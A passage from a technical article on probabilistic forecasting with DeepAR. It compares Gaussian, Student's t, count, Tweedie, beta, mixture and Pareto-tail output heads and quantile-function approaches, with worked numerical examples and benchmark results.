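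The network first fits roughly the best straight line through the wave and widens its standard deviation to match the errors. Errors above and below the line balance, so little pushes the mean away from it. Once the network starts to fit one end of the wave, the predicted standard deviation there falls towards 0.01, while elsewhere it stays near 0.28, the standard deviation of the wave. An error of a given size then has about 800 times as much influence in the well-fitted part, since $(0.28/0.01)^2 \approx 800$, and the badly fitted part hardly affects the weights any more.

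With the $\beta$-weighted loss, the gradient for the mean becomes $-e/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. At $\beta=0.5$, which Seitzer and colleagues recommend as a starting point, the ratio of 800 falls to 28. On 12 standard regression datasets, this setting matched the best accuracy for the mean on 7 and the best log-likelihood on 5, compared with 5 and 3 for the ordinary Gaussian loss. Squared error matched the best accuracy on all 12 but gives no variance, and a Student's t output matched the best log-likelihood on 10. The weighted loss is a compromise between an accurate mean and a high log-likelihood. The value of the weighted loss does not measure the quality of the model, so a forecaster should still monitor training with the ordinary log-likelihood.

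Giving less weight to high-variance observations is sometimes right. If half of the observations of a constant have a standard deviation of 1 and the other half 10, a plain average needs about 25 times as many observations as an average weighted by inverse variance to reach the same precision. Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Uncertainty*, defend the Gaussian loss for this reason, provided that the variances are known or consistently estimated. This condition does not hold early in training, when the network cannot distinguish noise from a pattern it has yet to learn. In a simulated task in which an agent moves an object, Seitzer and colleagues found that the observations the network had treated as noisy were the most important ones, because they recorded physical interactions.

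Later work suggests that the slowdown is often mild. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* generally did not observe it in networks trained until the mean had converged. On nine molecular properties, the weighted loss reduced the mean absolute error by at most 8% compared with the ordinary loss. The more serious fault was that the variances shrank almost to zero. A large network can fit its training values nearly exactly, and the gradient then reduces the standard deviation $\sigma$ at every step. Recalibrating the variance on held-out data largely solved this.

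*Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) came to a similar conclusion on a different task, inferring a simulator's parameters from its output. Switching to the weighted loss with $\beta=1$ left the forecasts overconfident and improved the log-likelihood less than a tenth as much as training the variance on errors from data the mean had not been trained on. A DeepAR user should therefore check and rescale the predicted standard deviations on later data, as described above, before changing the loss.

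Learning a variance can also improve the predicted mean. Cataldo (2026), in *Halo*, added a predicted scale to three point-forecasting networks and tested them on five electricity markets. Accuracy improved in 28 of 30 comparisons. Average squared error fell by 16.5% for the network with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and by 2.6% and 3.7% for the two with Gaussian outputs. The Gaussian networks used the weighted loss with $\beta=0.5$, so the result doesn't show how the ordinary Gaussian loss would have done.

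### The right mean and variance from the wrong shape

The best argument for the Gaussian also comes from the gradients, and it holds whatever the shape of the true distribution. Averaged over the possible next values, $-e/\sigma^2$ is zero exactly when $\mu$ is the true conditional mean. Given that mean, the average of $(\sigma^2-e^2)/\sigma^3$ is zero exactly when $\sigma^2$ is the true conditional variance.

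Using a Gaussian likelihood for data that may not be Gaussian is called quasi-maximum likelihood. Bollerslev and Wooldridge (1992), in *Quasi-maximum likelihood estimation and inference in dynamic models with time-varying covariances*, showed that the estimates are generally consistent, meaning they approach the true values as the data grow. The main condition is that the model specifies the conditional mean and variance correctly. For DeepAR, the network's state must therefore retain everything from the past that affects either of them. Training must also find the best weights and have enough data to avoid the overfitting that caused the shrinking variances above.

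This guarantee does not cover quantiles. For the product with gamma demand, the forecast mean and standard deviation approach the true values of 100 and 50 as data accumulates, but the forecast 0.99 quantile approaches 216 instead of the true 251.

Other distributions generally lack even the guarantee for the mean and variance. *Non-Gaussian Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation of GARCH Models* (2010) notes that a non-Gaussian likelihood does not generally give consistent estimates if the true errors follow a different distribution. Estimating an extra shape parameter solves this only if the true distribution belongs to the chosen family. A Laplace likelihood, for example, estimates the median, which is 92 for the gamma product. A planner who used the median as expected demand for many such products would underestimate total sales by 8%.

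Despite this guarantee, Gaussian training uses heavy-tailed data less efficiently than training with the correct likelihood, as *Improved estimation of dynamic models of conditional means and variances* (2024) also points out. Suppose the errors follow a Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. Gaussian training then needs 25% more observations to estimate a constant mean equally precisely, and 2.5 times as many to estimate a constant standard deviation. With 4 degrees of freedom or fewer, the fourth moment is infinite and the estimated variance converges more slowly than usual.

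A correct mean and variance are often enough for forecasts of totals. If nine weeks of gamma demand are independent, the total has mean 900 and standard deviation 150. Its 0.99 quantile is about 1,285, and the Gaussian gives 1,249, which is 3% too low, compared with 14% for a single week. Adding up independent values makes the distribution more symmetric, so the Gaussian is also more suitable for series that are already totals, such as the electricity use of a whole city. Adding up doesn't help when one shock affects all the parts at once.

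### How much a changing variance explains

Pooled data can look heavy-tailed only because the variance changes, as in the first section's example of calm and turbulent days. *Exchange Rate Returns Standardized by Realized Volatility are (Nearly) Gaussian* tests this explanation on returns for two major dollar exchange rates. Dividing each return by a volatility estimated from a model such as ARCH, the forerunner of GARCH, typically reduces the heavy tails but does not remove them. Dividing by realised volatility, which is computed from price movements within the same period, leaves returns that are very nearly Gaussian.

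The paper traces the difference to the information behind each estimate. Realised volatility is known only once the period is over, whereas ARCH models have to predict the spread from past data, as does DeepAR. Even if each day's outcome is exactly Gaussian, errors in the predicted standard deviation give the standardised errors heavy tails. If the predictions are typically off by a quarter in either direction, the standardised errors have a kurtosis of about 3.9 instead of 3. A Gaussian output can therefore account only for the predictable part of the changes in variance.

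### What the FinStressTS benchmark shows

*FinStressTS* offers the most favourable recent evidence for a Gaussian DeepAR. It simulates financial returns in six families of five settings each, covering volatility clustering, volatility that persists over several time scales, heavy tails, regime switching, jumps that trigger further jumps, and rare jumps. Each setting has 50 series of 2,000 steps, with the first 60% used for training, the next 20% for validation and the last 20% for testing. Each model uses the previous 96 steps to forecast one step ahead.

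DeepAR beat five other probabilistic models on CRPS in 24 settings, including all 15 with multi-scale volatility, heavy tails or self-exciting jumps, but only two of the five with rare jumps. The table gives the scores for three of the heavy-tailed settings and for the three rare-jump settings where DeepAR lost.

| Setting | DeepAR | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy tails | 0.737 | 0.847 |
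| Extreme tails | 0.757 | 0.919 |
| Worst-case tails | 0.765 | 0.854 |
| Rare jumps, very infrequent | 0.877 | 0.838 |
| Rare jumps, heavy-tailed sizes | 1.055 | 0.806 |
| Rare jumps, persistent background | 0.916 | 0.810 |

In the last three settings, the best model was TSFlow, which learns to transform simple random noise into a distribution of any shape. TSFlow also beat DeepAR in at least one regime-switching setting. But DeepAR must have won at least two of the five regime-switching settings, because its 24 wins include 17 in the four families above and at most five with volatility clustering. The paper's conclusion that DeepAR degrades "catastrophically" under regime switching is therefore too strong.

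The Gaussian also had an advantage when data were limited. DeepAR's score settled after little training data in the three families without regimes or jumps, while the more flexible models needed two to three times as much data to become competitive because they have to learn the shape of the distribution, which DeepAR assumes is Gaussian.

The 24 wins are less impressive given how the benchmark computes its score. It adds up the 50 series at each step, computes the CRPS of the forecast for the sum, and divides the average CRPS by the average absolute value of the sum. It also rescales each series to mean zero on the training data. For a Gaussian sum with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, forecasting the true distribution gives an expected CRPS of $s/\sqrt\pi$, and the average absolute value is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The best possible score is therefore $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, and it stays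 the same if $s$ changes predictably over time. A forecast that the sum will be exactly zero scores about 1.

In the ten settings with volatility clustering or multi-scale volatility, DeepAR scored around 0.73, close to the best possible score. Several of the other models scored around 1, no better than a forecast of zero with no uncertainty. Much of DeepAR's lead therefore comes from being compared with weak models, and the published comparison does not include a simple probabilistic baseline such as a Gaussian with constant variance.

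DeepAR's wins on heavy-tailed data are also weak evidence about the shape of its predicted distribution. If the sum follows a Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, the true distribution scores 0.75 and a Gaussian with the correct variance scores 0.77. The other models trailed DeepAR by far more than 0.02, so DeepAR would still have won with a clearly wrong shape.

Scoring only the sum can hide faults in single series. If 50 independent errors each follow a Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom, each has a kurtosis of 9, but their sum has one of only 3.12. In the heavy-tailed settings, summing dilutes some of the outliers in this way because they strike series independently, but it does not dilute the heavy-tailed shocks that all series share. Regime changes and rare jumps also affect the whole simulated market at once, so they remain visible in the sum. This may help to explain why DeepAR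 lost most of its six settings there.

The score also does not show whether the sum has the right spread. If the forecast standard deviation is $r$ times the correct one, the expected score for a Gaussian sum is $\sqrt{1+r^2}-r/\sqrt2$. A score of 0.735 could come from a standard deviation 36% too small or 44% too large. Too small a standard deviation is a real possibility, because DeepAR draws the errors of different series independently, although the simulated series share common shocks.

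Coverage and PIT histograms for individual series would show whether the Gaussian fits. The data generator is public, so others can run these checks. However, the published scores came from the models' original implementations where available, and the released code contains a separate version of DeepAR that may behave differently.

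## Choosing another standard distribution

To replace the Gaussian, a forecaster changes the output head and the likelihood but keeps the LSTM, the training windows and the sampling procedure. The new head computes one number for each parameter and maps it into the permitted range. Softplus keeps a parameter positive, as in the Gaussian head, and the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, keeps it between 0 and 1. When several weights must add up to 1, softmax exponentiates each number and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. The head must also restore the scale of the series. In the table, $\nu$ is DeepAR's scale factor.

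| Data | Distribution | Parameters and how the head keeps them valid | Use of the scale factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty real values | Student's t | centre (any value), scale (softplus), degrees of freedom (2 + softplus) | multiplies centre and scale |
| Counts | Negative binomial | mean and dispersion (softplus) | multiplies the mean; rules for the dispersion differ |
| Counts, mostly zero | Zero-inflated or hurdle negative binomial | as above, plus a probability (sigmoid) | applies to the count part only |
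| Amounts, mostly zero | Tweedie | mean and dispersion (softplus), power (1 + sigmoid) | divides the data beforehand |
| Shares | Beta | mean (sigmoid), concentration (softplus) | none |
| Several peaks | Gaussian mixture | weights (softmax), means (any value), standard deviations (softplus) | multiplies means and standard deviations |
| Rare extremes | Pareto tail on another distribution | tail scale (softplus), tail shape (sigmoid) | multiplies threshold and tail scale |

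### Student's t for bursts

Student's t has a centre $\mu$, a scale $s$ and a number of degrees of freedom $d$. Small values of $d$ give heavy tails, and the distribution approaches a Gaussian as $d$ grows. For an error $e = z-\mu$, the loss and its gradient for the centre are

$$L = \log s + \frac{d+1}{2}\log\!\left(1+\frac{e^2}{d\,s^2}\right) + C(d), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\mu} = -\frac{(d+1)\,e}{d\,s^2+e^2},$$

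where $C(d)$ does not depend on the error. Take $s=1$, $d=4$ and an outlier six units from the centre. The pull on the centre is $5\times6/(4+36)=0.75$, compared with 6 for a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The gradient for the scale is $-3.5$ instead of $-35$. With 4 degrees of freedom the pull is greatest at two units, where it is 1.25, and by 20 units it has fallen to 0.25. A single freak day therefore has little effect on the weights.

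The same property can do harm when large values are predictable. If a promotion lifts sales six scale units above the forecast, that day affects the fitted centre less than an ordinary day with an error of two units. The network can then be slow to learn the effect of promotions, even with a covariate that marks them. Plotting the errors on promotion days separately reveals this problem.

Another common mistake is to read the scale $s$ as the standard deviation. With $d$ degrees of freedom, the standard deviation is $s\sqrt{d/(d-2)}$, or 1.41 times the scale when $d = 4$. With 2 or fewer degrees of freedom, the variance is infinite, and the average of the sample paths changes sharply from run to run. Adding 2 to the softplus output keeps $d$ above 2. Even with 4 degrees of freedom, about one draw in 260 lies more than six scale units from the centre. A forecast with 100 paths of 52 weeks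 contains about 20 such draws, and the program feeds each of them back into the network.

Like the Gaussian, Student's t is symmetric, extends below zero and gives any exact value zero probability. It is therefore a poor choice for sales of slow-moving products, although several packages use it by default.

### The negative binomial for counts

Salinas and colleagues describe the negative binomial by its mean $\mu$ and a dispersion $\alpha$. The variance and the probability of zero are

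$$\mathrm{Var} = \mu+\alpha\mu^2, \qquad P(0) = (1+\alpha\mu)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

A negative binomial with a mean of 2 and $\alpha=0.5$ has a variance of $2+0.5\times4=4$, and its probability of a day without sales is $(1+1)^{-2}=25\%$. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance puts 16% of its probability below zero. Its 0.99 quantile is 6.7, while the negative binomial's is 9. If sales follow the negative binomial, a shop that stocks 7 units based on the Gaussian quantile would run short on 2% of days instead of the intended 1%.

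Scaling a count distribution involves a compromise. Salinas and colleagues multiply the mean by $\nu$ and divide $\alpha$ by $\sqrt\nu$. *Intermittent time series forecasting* (Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that scales the mean and leaves the dispersion unchanged. Suppose the network outputs a scaled mean of 1 and a dispersion of 0.5, and $\nu=100$. Both rules give a mean of 100, but the standard deviation is 24 under the DeepAR rule and 71 under the other. Drawing from the unscaled distribution and multiplying the draws by 100 would give a standard deviation of 122, but every forecast would then be a multiple of 100. (The appendix of the 2026 paper omits a factor of $1+\alpha\mu$ from this last variance.) A network can learn to correct for either rule, but a forecaster who moves trained weights between packages should check which rule each uses.

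The negative binomial cannot have a variance below its mean. If a customer has a standing order for exactly 10 units a day, the narrowest forecast with the right mean is a Poisson distribution, which has a standard deviation of 3.2 and a 0.99 quantile of 18. Training pushes $\alpha$ towards zero on such a series, which causes numerical errors. At $\alpha=10^{-6}$ the likelihood formula subtracts one term of about 12.8 million from another, and single precision rounds numbers of that size to the nearest integer. Setting a small minimum value for $\alpha$ avoids these errors.

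### What the original experiments compared

The DeepAR experiments are often cited as evidence for the negative binomial. Salinas and colleagues tested DeepAR on three sets of sales data: monthly demand for 1,046 car parts ("parts"), weekly sales of 534,884 Amazon products ("ec"), and a subset of 39,700 of these products ("ec-sub"). The older baselines included exponential smoothing, Croston's method for irregular demand, a negative binomial autoregression and a state-space model. They also trained two simpler recurrent networks for comparison, one with a Gaussian output and one with a negative binomial output.

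The table gives each network's error relative to the strongest earlier method, which scores 1. The error is the average of the 0.5-risk and 0.9-risk over several forecast periods.

| Network | Scaling | Choice of windows | parts | ec-sub | ec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | data divided by $\nu$ | uniform | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Plain negative binomial | none | uniform | 0.99 | 1.17 | 0.93 |
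| DeepAR, negative binomial | parameters scaled | weighted by $\nu$ | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

DeepAR's error on the Amazon subset is 36% lower than the Gaussian network's, but the two differ in distribution, scaling and the sampling of training windows. The plain negative binomial network improves only slightly on the Gaussian one, which may understate what the distribution contributes because the change also removes the scaling. No version combined a Gaussian with weighted sampling, or a scaled negative binomial with uniform sampling.

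The effect of the distribution is clearest on the car parts data, because scaling and sampling made little difference there. Switching from the Gaussian to the plain negative binomial cut the error from 1.19 to 0.99. Nearly all of the gain came at the median, where the error fell from 1.34 to 0.95, compared with 1.04 to 1.03 at the 0.9 quantile. This is consistent with the Gaussian's symmetry, which makes its median equal its mean, whereas the median of sparse, skewed demand lies well below the mean.

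Salinas and colleagues used a Gaussian output for hourly electricity use and road occupancy. On both datasets, they compared DeepAR's point accuracy with that of a matrix factorisation method. DeepAR's total absolute error was 7% of total electricity use, against 16% for matrix factorisation. For traffic, the figures were 17% and 20%. These results are weak evidence about whether the Gaussian shape was right.

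### Series that are mostly zeros

A negative binomial has one peak, and its dispersion controls both the share of zeros and the length of the tail. Consider a spare part that sells on one day in ten, usually in lots of about 20. A negative binomial needs a dispersion of about 42 to match the mean of 2 units a day and the 90% of days without sales. It then predicts sales of exactly one unit on 21% of the days with sales, although the part almost never sells as a single unit.

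A zero-inflated distribution adds a separate probability of zero to a count distribution that can also produce zeros. A model may therefore fit a series with many zeros almost equally well using a high added probability and moderate dispersion, or no added probability and high dispersion. The forecasts can still be good, but the added probability isn't a reliable estimate of, say, the chance that the shop was closed.

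A hurdle distribution avoids this ambiguity because all its zeros come from one source. In the version that Damato and colleagues tested, a sale occurs with probability $\pi$, and its size is one unit plus a negative binomial number of further units. The loss for a zero is $-\log(1-\pi)$, and the loss for a sale is $-\log\pi$ plus the count distribution's loss for the sale's size. For the spare part, only a tenth of the days provide information about order size, so the size parameters are the most likely to be poorly estimated.

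The usual scale factor also works poorly for such a series. Averaging over all days gives $\nu=3$ for the spare part, so an order of 20 enters the network as 6.7. Damato and colleagues instead scale by the mean of the non-zero values, so the same order enters as 1.

The Tweedie distribution describes a random number of orders, each of random size. The number of orders follows a Poisson distribution and the sizes follow a gamma distribution. Its three parameters are the mean $\mu$, a dispersion $\phi$ and a power $r$ between 1 and 2, with

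$$\mathrm{Var} = \phi\mu^r, \qquad P(0) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^{2-r}}{\phi\,(2-r)}\right).$$

A Tweedie distribution with mean 2, variance 4 and power $r=1.5$ has a 13.5% probability of exactly zero. Rounding its values to whole units raises this to 27%, close to the negative binomial's 25%. A zero-inflated Poisson with the same mean and variance gives 37%. Because the mean and variance alone don't determine the share of days without sales, a forecaster should compare the predicted share with the observed one.

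A Tweedie variable can take any positive value, so it also suits daily revenue, which a count distribution cannot describe. For the same reason, the program can divide the data by a scale factor before training and multiply the draws by it afterwards. In *Intermittent time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood*, Damato, Azzimonti and Corani (2025) fitted a separate model to each series. On online retail data, the scaled 0.99 quantile loss rose from 2.98 to 3.39 when they did not scale the data first, which they attribute to numerical problems when demand is high.

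In the 2026 comparison, Damato and colleagues attached the negative binomial, hurdle and Tweedie heads to several networks, including DeepAR, and tested them on more than 40,000 series from five datasets. The Tweedie head was generally the most accurate at the 0.99 quantile. At lower quantiles, no head was consistently the most accurate, and the ranking changed with the network and the dataset. The detailed comparison of heads used two networks that output all horizons at once, so it is only indirect evidence of how a Tweedie head would perform in DeepAR.

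### The Tweedie loss in the M5 competition

The best-known use of the Tweedie distribution with DeepAR is Jeon and Seong's entry in the M5 competition. They also trained on sampled past values and combined several models. Teams in the competition submitted point forecasts for 30,490 series of Walmart sales, each covering one product in one store (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022, *M5 accuracy competition*). The organisers also scored the totals for stores, states and product categories. The score was a squared-error measure that gave more weight to series with higher revenue.

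The preprint *M5 accuracy competition* (2021) lists the scores of the top 50 of 5,507 teams. Jeon and Seong's third-placed entry scored 0.536, 20.2% better than the best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing. Among the top 50 teams, they had the most accurate forecasts for single products, both across all stores and within each state. The winner scored 0.520 with LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and also trained with a Tweedie objective.

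These results are not evidence that the Tweedie distribution describes sales well. Jeon and Seong used the Tweedie loss, a simplification that produces only a point forecast:

$$L(\mu) = -\,z\,\frac{\mu^{1-r}}{1-r}+\frac{\mu^{2-r}}{2-r}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\mu} = \frac{\mu-z}{\mu^{r}}.$$

The average gradient is zero when $\mu$ is the true mean, whatever the distribution of sales. Dividing by $\mu^r$ gives less weight to errors on days with high expected sales, when sales also vary more. These properties make it a sensible loss for a competition that scores means. But the formula fixes $\phi$ at 1 and drops a factor of the density that depends on $z$, $\phi$ and $r$, because computing that factor requires an infinite sum.

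Damato and colleagues tested this shortcut by using the simplified formula as if it were a likelihood. On the M5 data, the scaled loss at the median was 1.80, against 1.79 for the full density. At the 0.99 quantile it was 1.37 against 1.16, because the simplified version has shorter tails. The full density is practical to compute, since the terms of the sum rise to a peak and then fall, and a program usually needs only a few of them. A forecaster who wants quantiles is therefore better served by software that offers a Tweedie distribution than by software with only a Tweedie loss.

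Tree models can also produce probabilistic forecasts. In *Forecasting with trees*, Januschowski, Wang and Torkkola report preliminary experiments in which a general technique for obtaining distributions from such models made M5's winning entry highly competitive in the companion contest on uncertainty.

### The beta for shares

A beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1, such as the share of a road that vehicles occupy. It can be described by its mean $m$ and a concentration $c$, which give a variance of $m(1-m)/(1+c)$. For a mean occupancy of 0.10 and a concentration of 9, the standard deviation is 0.095. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would put 15% of its probability below zero.

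Because the limits are fixed, the head must not apply a scale factor, but a forecaster can still scale the network's inputs. Data with other known limits, such as the energy stored in a battery that holds at most 40 kilowatt-hours, only need to be divided by the limit.

When the beta distribution fails, the cause is usually exact zeros and ones in the data. AWS recommends it for values "between 0 and 1 inclusive", but when $mc>1$ the density at zero is zero, which makes the loss infinite. When $mc<1$ the density at zero is infinite, and the network can lower the loss without limit. Programs often move these values slightly inwards, for example from 0 to 0.001, and the size of the shift affects the fit. If exact zeros or ones are common, as with empty roads or full batteries, it is better to give them their own probabilities, as a hurdle distribution does for zero.

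### Mixtures for several peaks

A mixture of $K$ Gaussians has the density

$$f(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,N(z;\,\mu_k,\sigma_k^2),$$

so the head outputs $3K$ numbers. For the running machine in the previous section, which has a 5% chance of stopping in the next hour, two components can describe the next value properly. One has weight 0.95 and lies near 150 kilowatts, and the other has weight 0.05 and lies near 50. Each draw then lands close to one of these levels, and the network no longer receives values from the empty range between them.

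Mixtures are harder to train than single distributions. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the mean of component $k$ is $q_k(z-\mu_k)/\sigma_k^2$, where $q_k$ is the probability, given the current parameters, that the observation came from that component. For an observation of 150, a component at 50 with a standard deviation of 5 has a $q_k$ of roughly $e^{-200}$. A component that starts far from all the data therefore gets almost no gradient and may never become useful. Starting with wide components at different levels helps. A component can also collapse onto a repeated value such as zero, as a single Gaussian can, while the other components cover the remaining data. The same floor under the standard deviations prevents this.

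*TimeGMM* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a Gaussian mixture with a transformer, a type of network that compares all parts of its input with one another. The model subtracts the mean of each input window, divides by the window's standard deviation, and splits the result into a trend and a seasonal part. One pass through the network gives the mixture's weights, means and standard deviations for every future step, and the head converts the means and standard deviations back to the original units. The training loss is the negative log-likelihood plus the squared error of the mixture's mean and a penalty on weights that do not add up to 1.

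Liu and colleagues apply softmax to the weights only when testing, which is questionable. If the weights already add up to about 1, softmax makes them more equal. Weights of 0.95 and 0.05, for example, become 0.71 and 0.29, so a machine with a 5% chance of stopping would appear to have a 29% chance.

TimeGMM nevertheless had the best CRPS in 26 of 28 comparisons with four other models, across seven datasets and four horizons from 96 to 720 steps. One competitor did better on electricity use at the two longest horizons. The comparisons did not include DeepAR. Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the model to see what each contributed. The table shows the CRPS averaged over the four horizons. The ETT datasets record the condition of electricity transformers.

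| Dataset | Full model | Without the mixture | Without the normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | 0.2378 | 0.2407 | 0.2743 |
| ETTm2 | 0.1409 | 0.1440 | 0.1588 |
| ETTh2 | 0.1677 | 0.1681 | 0.2036 |
| Weather | 0.0585 | 0.0613 | 0.0611 |

Removing the mixture raised the CRPS by 0.2% to 5%, while removing the normalisation raised it by 4% to 21%. On the transformer data, accounting for each window's level and spread therefore mattered more than the shape of the output. For similar data, subtracting the window's average is probably worth trying in DeepAR before adding mixture components. However, CRPS is not very sensitive to shape, so a log score or a PIT histogram might have shown a larger benefit from the mixture.

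### Pareto tails for extremes

When a decision depends on very rare values, a forecaster can keep one distribution for ordinary values and attach a generalised Pareto distribution above a high threshold $u$. The threshold is often a fixed quantile of the ordinary distribution, such as the 0.95 quantile. For values beyond it,

$$P(Z>u+x \mid Z>u) = \left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\tau}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The head predicts the tail's scale $\tau$ and shape $\xi$. A larger $\xi$ means a heavier tail, and the mean is infinite when $\xi \geq 1$. A sigmoid is therefore a safer choice than softplus for $\xi$, because it keeps the value below 1.

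Suppose 5% of days have demand above 200 units and $\tau=40$. The 0.999 quantile is 356 units as $\xi$ approaches 0, 465 if $\xi=0.25$, and 686 if $\xi=0.5$. With 100 observations above the threshold, which takes about 2,000 days, the standard error of an estimate of a constant $\xi$ is about 0.125. The data from one product therefore hardly distinguish between these three forecasts. A global model can pool the extreme days of many products, which helps if their tails are similar. If a storm caused all of those extremes in the same week, pooling adds much less information than the number of observations suggests.

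A threshold set too low lets ordinary busy days determine the shape of the tail, while one set too high leaves almost no observations. Besher and colleagues list rare extremes among the problems that probabilistic forecasting research has not addressed sufficiently.

### The choice the user still has to make

The user chooses the distribution family before training, and the network then uses it for every series and date. The network can adjust the parameters, which lets some families approximate others. A Student's t with many degrees of freedom is almost Gaussian, and a negative binomial with very low dispersion is almost Poisson. But a negative binomial has only one peak, whatever its dispersion, so it can't produce the second peak needed for a spare part that sells in lots of 20. A retailer could train separate models for fast sellers and spare parts, but each network would learn from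 less data, and a product that moved from one group to the other would change models.

Damato and colleagues recommend choosing the head by cross-validation, using the quantiles that matter for the decision. In their results for one simple network on 1,191 daily retail series, the ranking of three distributions reversed between the 0.95 and 0.99 quantiles. At the 0.95 quantile, the scaled loss was 0.39 lower with the hurdle distribution than with the negative binomial, and 0.49 higher with the Tweedie. At the 0.99 quantile, it was 0.92 higher with the hurdle distribution and 0.40 lower with the Tweedie. For these products, a shop that accepts running out on one day in 20 would choose the hurdle distribution, and a shop that accepts it on one day in 100 would choose the Tweedie.

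## Letting the network learn the shape of the distribution

If no standard family fits, the network can learn the distribution's shape from the data. Gouttes, Rasul and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks*, note that forecasters often choose a family such as the Gaussian for computational convenience rather than because it matches the data. Their method and similar ones remove that choice but need more data, especially to estimate the tails.

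### A list of quantiles

The simplest replacement for a parametric family of distributions is a list of quantiles. MQ-RNN, a direct forecaster that Wen and colleagues built at Amazon, outputs one number for each chosen quantile level and each future week. Its training loss sums the quantile losses over all levels, weeks and forecast dates, and users can give more weight to the levels that matter most.

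This loss is robust to outliers because its gradient doesn't depend on the size of the miss. For a predicted $p$ quantile, the gradient is $-p$ if the outcome is above the prediction and $1-p$ if it is below. An outcome six standard deviations above the prediction therefore has the same effect as one that is one standard deviation above, whereas under a Gaussian loss its effect would be larger.

Very large models have also proved easier to train when they output quantiles. Toto is a foundation model, trained on many datasets so that it can forecast new series without retraining. Its first version output a mixture of Student's t distributions. *Toto 2.0* (2026) reports that this output became numerically unstable in larger models and diverged when predictions approached zero. The new version predicts nine quantiles, at levels 0.1 to 0.9.

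The drawback is that the quantiles can cross. Each quantile has its own weights in the last layer, and nothing forces the predicted values to increase with the quantile level. If the network predicts a 0.9 quantile of 150 and a 0.95 quantile of 146, the probability of a value between 146 and 150 would have to be $-0.05$.

Sorting the predictions fixes this and always lowers the total loss. The quantile loss is $p(z-q)+\max(q-z,0)$. Swapping two predictions leaves the sum of the second terms unchanged, so any change in the total comes from the first terms. In the example, the swap lowers the total by $(0.95-0.9)\times(150-146)=0.2$, whatever the outcome $z$. Toto 2.0 sorts its quantiles this way.

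Park, Maddix and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Quantile Functions without Quantile Crossing for Distribution-free Time Series Forecasting*, measured how often quantiles cross in a convolutional version of MQ-RNN with five quantile levels. On electricity data, 1.3% of neighbouring quantiles crossed. On traffic data, 42% did, but that network had learned little, since its average quantile loss was nearly ten times that of a Gaussian head. Frequent crossing may therefore be a sign of failed training, and sorting the quantiles would hide that sign.

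Sorting the quantiles doesn't supply missing levels. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a forecast given as a list of quantiles is usually only as detailed as that list. A shop that needs the 0.99 quantile can't get it from a list that ends at 0.9. DeepAR also has to draw a value at every step, and a few quantiles don't define a complete distribution to draw from.

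### A quantile function made of straight lines

All four of DeepAR's authors contributed to *Probabilistic Forecasting with Spline Quantile Function RNNs* (2019). Its model, SQF-RNN, keeps the recurrent network but outputs a complete quantile function $q(p)$, which gives the quantile for any level $p$ between 0 and 1. The function consists of $L$ straight pieces:

$$q(p)=\gamma+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(b_l-b_{l-1})\,\max(p-d_l,\,0),\qquad b_0=0,\quad d_1=0.$$

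Here $\gamma$ is the lowest possible value, $b_l$ is the slope of piece $l$, and $d_l$ is the knot, the level at which that piece starts. The head outputs $2L+1$ numbers: $\gamma$, the slopes and the widths of the pieces. Softplus keeps the slopes positive, so quantiles cannot cross, and softmax makes the widths add up to 1. Multiplying $\gamma$ and the slopes by the scale factor restores the scale of the series.

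Suppose the head outputs $\gamma=60$ and three pieces for tomorrow's umbrella sales.

| Levels | Slope | Sales | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 80 | 60 to 100 | 0.0125 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 100 | 100 to 140 | 0.0100 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 600 | 140 to 200 | 0.0017 |

The 0.8 quantile is $100+0.3\times100=130$. To draw a sample, the program picks a random level between 0 and 1 and returns the quantile at that level. A level of 0.95 gives 170. The density within each piece is constant and equals 1 divided by the slope, so it is low in steep pieces, such as those in a thin tail, and high in nearly flat ones.

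SQF-RNN trains on CRPS, which has a closed form for such a function. If the shop sells 120 umbrellas, the program first finds the level of that outcome, which is $0.5+20/100=0.7$. It then integrates the squared distribution function $F$ below the outcome and the square of $1-F$ above it. On a piece with slope $b$, each integral is $b/3$ times a difference of cubes:

$$\tfrac{80}{3}(0.5^3)+\tfrac{100}{3}(0.7^3-0.5^3)+\tfrac{100}{3}(0.3^3-0.1^3)+\tfrac{600}{3}(0.1^3)=3.33+7.27+0.87+0.20=11.67.$$

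Training on the likelihood instead would be risky for a product with many days of zero sales, because the network could flatten a piece of the quantile function at zero and raise the density there without limit, just as a Gaussian's standard deviation can collapse. Under CRPS, a flat piece is harmless and can be useful. For the spare part that sells in lots of 20 on one day in ten, a flat piece at zero up to level 0.9, then a short steep piece and another flat piece near 20, would describe the demand well.

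The function ends at level 1, so no sample in the umbrella example can exceed 200. If the shop sold 260 umbrellas, the likelihood would be zero and the log score infinite, but the CRPS would be 138, and its gradient would still move the upper end outwards.

### Fixed levels, increments and tails

Park and colleagues argue that the freedom to move the knots makes the spline hard to train. Their incremental quantile function fixes the quantile levels in advance. The head outputs the lowest quantile and a non-negative increment for each following level, so the quantiles cannot cross. Straight lines connect the quantiles, and exponential tails extend the function at both ends.

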